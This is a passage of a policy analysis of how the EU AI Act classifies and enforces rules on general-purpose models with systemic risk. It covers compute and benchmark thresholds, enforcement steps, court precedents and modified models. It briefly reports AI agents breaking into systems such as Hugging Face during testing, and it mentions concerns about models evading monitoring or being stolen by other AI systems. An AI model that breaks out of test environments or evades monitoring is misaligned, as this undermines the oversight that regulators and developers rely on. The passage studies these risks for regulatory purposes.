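The proposed benchmark basket can't measure ESM3's capability because it uses questions in English and programming tasks, which a protein model can't process. ESM3 would get no meaningful score, and a regulator could mistake that for a low one.

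### Discrimination, hallucination and the environment

Hacker and colleagues made a similar comparison using kinds of harm instead of particular models. They applied the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and their own four dimensions to three disputed examples.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Their own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Systemic, and named in the law | Systemic, on mixed evidence | Systemic |
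| Hallucination | Systemic only where a very large platform or search engine uses AI | Doubtful | Generally systemic |
| Environmental damage | Systemic, though not named in the law | Systemic | Systemic |

Discrimination is the clearest case under the Digital Services Act, which refers directly to the right to non-discrimination. The AI Act requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and the research on this is mixed. Further training with human feedback can reduce open bias in larger models, but hidden bias seems to grow with size in some model families. Hacker and colleagues conclude that discrimination qualifies, partly because companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more. They also find an effect on the Union market, since biased hiring keeps workers out of suitable jobs and biased credit scoring keeps borrowers from capital.

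The three frameworks diverge most clearly on hallucination. Platform law covers false statements about candidates or private individuals, but only if a very large platform or search engine has built AI into its service. The AI Act is harder to apply because better models make fewer false statements. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for GPT-4, both now old models. They argue that people may believe a better model's mistakes more readily. On those figures, users would have to be at least 38 per cent more likely to act on each false answer from GPT-4 for it to do more harm per question. This is possible, but nobody has shown it, and Hacker and colleagues call their own argument a narrow road.

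The paper treats discrimination and hallucination differently without a good reason. If wide use makes discrimination specific to the most advanced models, it should do the same for hallucination, because the same people use the same models. If wide use isn't enough, the paper's argument that discrimination is specific to those models rests on the mixed evidence about bias. The view that wide use isn't enough seems more consistent with the Act, which mentions reach separately from high-impact capabilities.

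The Digital Services Act has no category for environmental damage, so Hacker and colleagues rely on its references to public health and fundamental rights. Under the AI Act, they argue that the most advanced models use disproportionate energy, especially when they reason at length before answering, which helps with the requirement that the risk be specific to such models. But carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere, not through products built on the model, and they don't explain how emissions would spread "at scale across the value chain".

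Under their own criteria, all three examples are systemic. The criteria exclude isolated errors, even serious ones such as ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder, as long as such errors stay exceptional. But they set no number for when errors stop being exceptional. Environmental damage also qualifies on grounds that apply to any industry with high emissions, such as steel or aviation, so it doesn't help separate systemic AI risk from other pollution.

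### Can a combination handle all five cases?

Capability tests and reach tests each catch two cases that the other misses: Mythos Preview and the model behind the Hugging Face break-in for capability, and the older model and Grok for reach. Using both would cover four of the five cases. They would still miss ESM3, because it is advanced only in its own field and nobody knows how many people use it.

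The irreversibility test flags the open version of ESM3, but also every harmless translation model with published weights. The other tests also produce false alarms. The Digital Services Act's user threshold covers Zalando, an online shop, and the compute threshold still covers Llama 3.1 405B, even though better models appeared long ago.

A law could regulate any model that meets at least one of the six tests. That would catch all five cases, but it could also catch many ordinary models. If each test wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models, and the errors were independent, 47 per cent of ordinary models would meet at least one test. Requiring two tests would cut this to about 11 per cent, but it could miss ESM3. It would also count much the same evidence of capability twice for Mythos Preview. Requiring all six would catch none of the cases.

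A more promising combination has three separate routes:

- evidence of a dangerous capability in a particular field, whatever the training compute, with stricter duties before a developer publishes the weights;
- wide use, together with evidence that essential services depend on the model or that its harms reach many people in the same way;
- a serious incident, including one during testing.

Mythos Preview would qualify by the first route, and the older model and Grok by the second. The model that broke into Hugging Face would qualify by the third if it hadn't already qualified on its capabilities. ESM3 would qualify by the first route only if experiments showed that it makes a dangerous task substantially easier, and Qureshi and colleagues don't have that evidence. Someone would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, essential or serious.

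These routes fit the five cases partly because the cases suggested them, so the fit doesn't validate them. Even if the five had been drawn at random from systemic cases, a combination that misses 45 per cent of such cases would have a 5 per cent chance of catching all five. To measure false alarms, a regulator would have to try the tests on models that nearly everyone considers ordinary, and the five cases include none.

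## Can the tests be enforced and defended in court?

A regulator needs evidence to apply even good tests, and a company that dislikes the result can challenge it in court. Under the EU AI Act, the company that built a model usually holds most of the evidence, and who has to prove what depends largely on whether the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

### One model, from notification to fine

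Suppose the developer of the clinics' model plans a larger version and calculates on 1 March that training it will take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. The developer must therefore notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps months before training ends.

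The developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the model does pose one. If it finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the regulated class. Timing also disadvantages the developer, because Article 52 expects the arguments to come with the notification. A developer that notifies on time has a training plan but no finished model to test, so it can offer only forecasts, for instance from the results of smaller models.

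If the new version needed only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the burden of proof would shift to the Commission, which would have to designate the model and show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of frontier models. The Commission could do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level. It has to give reasons but doesn't have to prove the risk.

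A provider must wait six months after a designation before it can ask for a reassessment, and it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Article 52 gives this right only to providers whose models the Commission has designated, and it has no matching procedure for a model that entered the class through the presumption and has since fallen far behind the frontier.

| Step | Who holds most of the evidence | Who has to show what |
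|---|---|---|
| Notification | Provider | Provider: that the model meets the high-impact condition |
| Rebuttal | Provider | Provider: that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
| Designation | Provider, and companies that build on the model | Commission: capabilities or impact equivalent to those of frontier models |
| Reassessment | Provider | Provider: new reasons since the designation |
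| Evaluation | Provider, until it gives access | Commission: the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request |
| Risk-reduction measures | Commission, from its evaluation | Commission: a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Fine | Both | Commission: an intentional or negligent breach |

The Commission is weakest at the designation step because its case depends on information that others hold. Under Article 91, it can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires, including a record of training compute. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making the request.

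Testing the model is harder, because Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for only two purposes: to check a provider's compliance when the documents aren't enough, and to investigate the systemic risks of models already classified as posing them. Since the second purpose doesn't cover unclassified models, the Commission may have to designate a model before it can run the tests needed to justify the designation. It can partly avoid this problem by using the public version of the model as any customer would, or by relying on outside research. Neither would reveal much about a model with few users, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

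Companies that build products on a model can also supply evidence. The maker of the clinics' dosing software could complain to the AI Office about the model's developer through a channel for downstream providers. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the company would have to explain why it qualifies, give reasons for the complaint and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The company can document its own product's wrong doses but can't see whether other products make the same mistakes, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. The clinics couldn't use this channel, because they only use the software.

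If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may prefer to offer a commitment, such as sending every update to ten clinics before the others. The Commission can make the commitment binding and close the matter, which avoids a long dispute over whether the risk was systemic.

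The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The fixed amount is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15 per cent of its turnover. Stan notes that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation. The maximum is the same as for breaking the safety duties, so a company can't swap a large fine for a small one by hiding a serious breach.

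### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. Until then it relied on providers to cooperate. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an AI Office official as saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the training data summary that the Act requires.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had said more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wrote about the requests. The Star's *EU questions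 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that she published it that weekend, and 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other was about safety and security and went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on those evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The lack of a request therefore doesn't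 show that the Commission considers a developer's model safe.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a provider. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI *systems*, although they can be fined for a false answer. Providers of general-purpose *models* can also be fined for ignoring the request. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's account suggests that the AI Office expected companies to have checked for themselves whether their models met the criteria.

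*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after the break-ins by AI agents during tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies are the main source for most of the answers.

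The organisations behind an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, are concerned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission has begun to build secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. The Commission has also proposed an implementing regulation that would let it require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to CMS. With the weights, evaluators could repeat the provider's safety tests and check what the model does without its safeguards. They couldn't determine the training compute from the weights, so they would still need records from the provider or its suppliers of computing power.

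Testing also takes people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gives the number working on AI safety as 40. The two figures may cover slightly different groups. The advocacy group Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, thinks the staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

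So far, the European Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its formal powers. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have announced a designation under Article 52, a fine on a model provider, a ruling on a rebuttal or a delegated act changing the thresholds. The Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when these are not enough. Dialogue can produce safety improvements faster than a lawsuit, but other companies don't learn which arguments the Commission accepted, and the courts have nothing to review.

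Some researchers want a firmer approach. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years and wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. The Commission also faces pressure to be more lenient. President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law. Such pressure gives the Commission even more reason to choose a first case it can defend.

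Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* explains that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. If the clinics' software runs on one of these models, the Commission can't yet fine the model's provider for failing to assess the risk of wrong doses.

### A fixed number or an open standard?

With a compute threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer knows before training whether the law will cover its model, and also how to avoid being covered. A company that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could cut this to 9.9 × 10²⁴, about 6 per cent less, and lose little capability. A company that planned to use 5 × 10²⁵ would have to give up four-fifths of its compute, so training less is tempting only for companies just above the threshold. Techniques that raise capability without adding to the official compute count make avoidance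 tempting for more companies.

Wouter Seinen, a partner at Pinsent Masons, also doubts that a rule based on compute is technology-neutral, because it may make little sense for models trained on quantum computers.

An open standard, such as "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of frontier models, is harder to design around because the regulator can look at what the model does. But it takes longer to apply, and the company can dispute each step. Even under the Digital Services Act's simple user threshold, the Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria without weights, so a designation under it could easily take longer.

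A presumption with a right of rebuttal avoids much of this work. Suppose that a close examination of one model takes one person a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A unit of 36 people would need more than four and a half years to examine them all. If the law presumes that all 165 belong in the class and one provider in ten contests it, the same unit would need about five and a half months. If rebuttal is so easy that every company tries it, the presumption saves no time.

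Bank regulators combine a score with supervisory judgement, so they can add a bank that scores below the cut-off if they document their reasons. The same approach suits AI models with unusual risks, such as a protein model or one that controls power grids. It gives the supervisor more freedom than a presumption does, but the supervisor has to prove more when it departs from the score.

A third mixed form is a number that the regulator reviews on a fixed schedule. Erben and colleagues, for example, recommend reviewing the compute threshold twice a year. EU procedure makes this difficult. The Commission has to change the thresholds by delegated act, and the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect just as the next review begins.

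The Commission could instead adopt a formula once, such as one tied to the largest known training run, and publish the resulting number every six months. Parliament and the member states would review the formula, and the later numbers would follow from it. It is unclear whether the Act permits a formula, since Article 51 refers to amending "thresholds".

### What the courts have accepted

No court has yet ruled on the AI Act's tests for systemic risk. The closest American precedent involves the insurer MetLife. In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, designated MetLife as a company whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The law gave the council ten factors to consider, plus any other risk-related factor it found appropriate, but set no numerical threshold that would decide the matter.

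MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned the designation for three main reasons:

- The council's own guidance had promised to examine how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The council examined only what would happen if MetLife were in distress, and didn't admit that it had changed its approach.
- It assumed that MetLife's trading partners would suffer serious losses, without estimating how large the losses would be.
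- It refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

The Commission could repeat the first fault if it designated ESM3, the protein model, which doesn't meet the indicative test for general-purpose models in the Commission's own guidelines. Under a principle of EU law similar to Judge Collyer's, an institution can depart from its published guidelines in a particular case only if it gives good reasons. The Commission would be safer revising the guidelines first.

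The Commission could easily repeat the second fault by listing the thousand clinics and assuming that all of them would pass on a wrong dose. The council treated MetLife's partners in a similar way. If an investigation found that 700 clinics had pharmacists who caught such errors, the Commission could defend an estimate based on the other 300. It would have to show the court how it had estimated harm from exposure, though the estimate would not have to be exact.

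MetLife's case has limited authority even in the United States. The government appealed, but both sides dropped the appeal in 2018 before a higher court decided it. European judges also apply different rules. When the Commission makes a complex technical assessment, they mainly check whether it got the facts right, followed the procedure, gave reasons and avoided obvious errors, so they might accept a rougher estimate than Judge Collyer did.

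The EU's General Court has more readily accepted numbers that the legislature itself chose. In September 2025 it dismissed a challenge by Zalando, the online shop, to its designation as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act. Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform. It argued that only about 30 million of its more than 83 million users should count, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The court held that because Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen the other sellers' content, the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

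For AI, this ruling supports placing the risk of poor records on the company that could have kept better ones. A provider that can't separate its EU users from the rest might have to accept a count that includes both. The argument is weaker when another company holds the data, as when others host an open-weight model and its developer can't record who uses it.

Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users itself, arguing among other things that online marketplaces don't pose systemic risks and that the duties violated its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court rejected this in November 2025. It held that the legislature had wide discretion and had made no obvious error in deciding that very large platforms, including marketplaces, could pose such risks. A court can therefore uphold a threshold even if it covers some companies that seem harmless. The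 AI Act's presumption should be at least as easy to defend in this respect, because it lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, while the user threshold has no exception for low risk.

In September 2025, the Commission lost two other cases, brought by Meta and TikTok, over how it counted their users. It charges very large platforms a yearly supervisory fee that depends partly on the number of users. The General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees for 2023. It found that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act and not in the individual decisions. The court left the decisions in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure, and it did not rule that the companies owed nothing.

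The same objection could arise over training compute. Counting reusable synthetic data, for instance, can bring a model under the presumption. The Commission has set out its method in guidelines, but Article 53 of the AI Act allows it to adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate compute for a provider's technical documentation. A developer whose model is near the threshold could cite Meta and TikTok to argue that a method with such consequences belongs in a delegated act.

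The Commission could answer that the Digital Services Act required a delegated act for the fee method, while Article 53 only permits one and concerns documentation, not classification. It could add that recital 111 already mentions synthetic data. These are good answers, but the Commission could avoid the argument by adopting the delegated act. For the same reason, it could use delegated acts to set the parts of other tests that decide who has legal duties, such as the reference model for a benchmark score or the number of monthly requests that makes someone a user.

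All four European cases were first-instance rulings, which the Court of Justice can overturn on points of law. But in those cases, as in MetLife's, the judges were readier to accept a crude measure from the right body than a more careful one that a regulator had introduced without following the required procedure.

### When is a modified model a new one?

Suppose the company that makes the clinics' dosing software fine-tunes the developer's model on medical records. If the result counts as a new model, the software company may itself be the provider of a model with systemic risk, with its own duty to notify the Commission. Otherwise, the duties stay with the developer, which may never have seen the medical records.

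The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set another compute threshold, this one for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning with 2 per cent of the original compute would take 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

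The AI Office's working document from spring 2025 proposed a fixed line for systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, as Pinsent Masons reports. A modification of Llama with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have crossed the proposed line but is far below the final one. The fixed line survives as a fallback for companies that don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. Oddly, for a model as large as Llama, a company that doesn't know the figure faces a line nearly four times lower than a company that does.

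Few companies need to worry about either threshold. The AI Office assumed in 2025 that no existing modification was large enough to bring a downstream company under the rules for systemic risk, and called that threshold "forward-looking". A company that crosses a threshold is responsible only for its modification.

The rule is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than how much the model changes. In an example from Erben and colleagues, a small model improved greatly at school mathematics after 2 per cent more training, far below the threshold. Removing a model's safeguards may take even less. Conversely, a company could use 40 per cent of the original compute to teach a model Finnish and add nothing dangerous.

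Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose looking at behaviour in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study in the Joint Research Centre's series on the AI Act. They describe two direct measures. The first compares how well the old and new versions do at different kinds of task (their capability profiles). The second compares their answers question by question.

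The second measure can reveal changes that the first misses. Suppose both versions answer 900 of 1,000 dosing questions correctly, but the old one's errors all concern adults and the new one's all concern children. A profile with a single score for dosing would show no change, while comparing the answers would show that 200 (20 per cent) had switched between right and wrong. Doctors who had learned to double-check adult doses would now need to check children's doses instead.

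Testing every modification this way would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indirect measures, such as the fine-tuning method, the compute used and the amount of new data. They suggest experiments to find out which of these predict changes in behaviour. The Commission adopted the one-third rule, an indirect measure of this kind, before anyone had done such experiments.

They decline to say how much change makes a model new, because they consider that a legal and political question and see no objective threshold. A small change can also matter more than a large one. If 1 per cent of a model's answers change and all of them concern nerve agents, the modification deserves more attention than one that changes 10 per cent of its answers, all about poetry. A regulator would have to choose which questions to test the model on as well as the threshold, and a company could challenge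 both choices.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems offer a different solution, since a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this would work for general-purpose models, because the provider would have to predict the limits of how further training could change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and don't expect one soon.

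The best available option is probably to keep the one-third rule as the general test and add a narrow behavioural test for dangerous capabilities. For example, a company that fine-tuned a model on virology data would run the same few safety tests before and after, and would have to notify the Commission if the results rose by more than a published margin. The original developer would have to share its tests and earlier results, because a small software company is unlikely to have either.

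The original developer's own changes are simpler to handle. The guidelines treat everything the developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, so it can't escape its duties by releasing an update under a new name. The same approach would stop a developer from splitting its users among several versions to stay below a user threshold.

However, these rules appear in guidelines, which don't bind the courts. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed having guidance while there are no court decisions, but pointed out that the Court of Justice could later take a different view. A company that fine-tunes a model using 40 per cent of the model's original training compute, and whose tests show no new danger, would be well placed to ask the court to do so.
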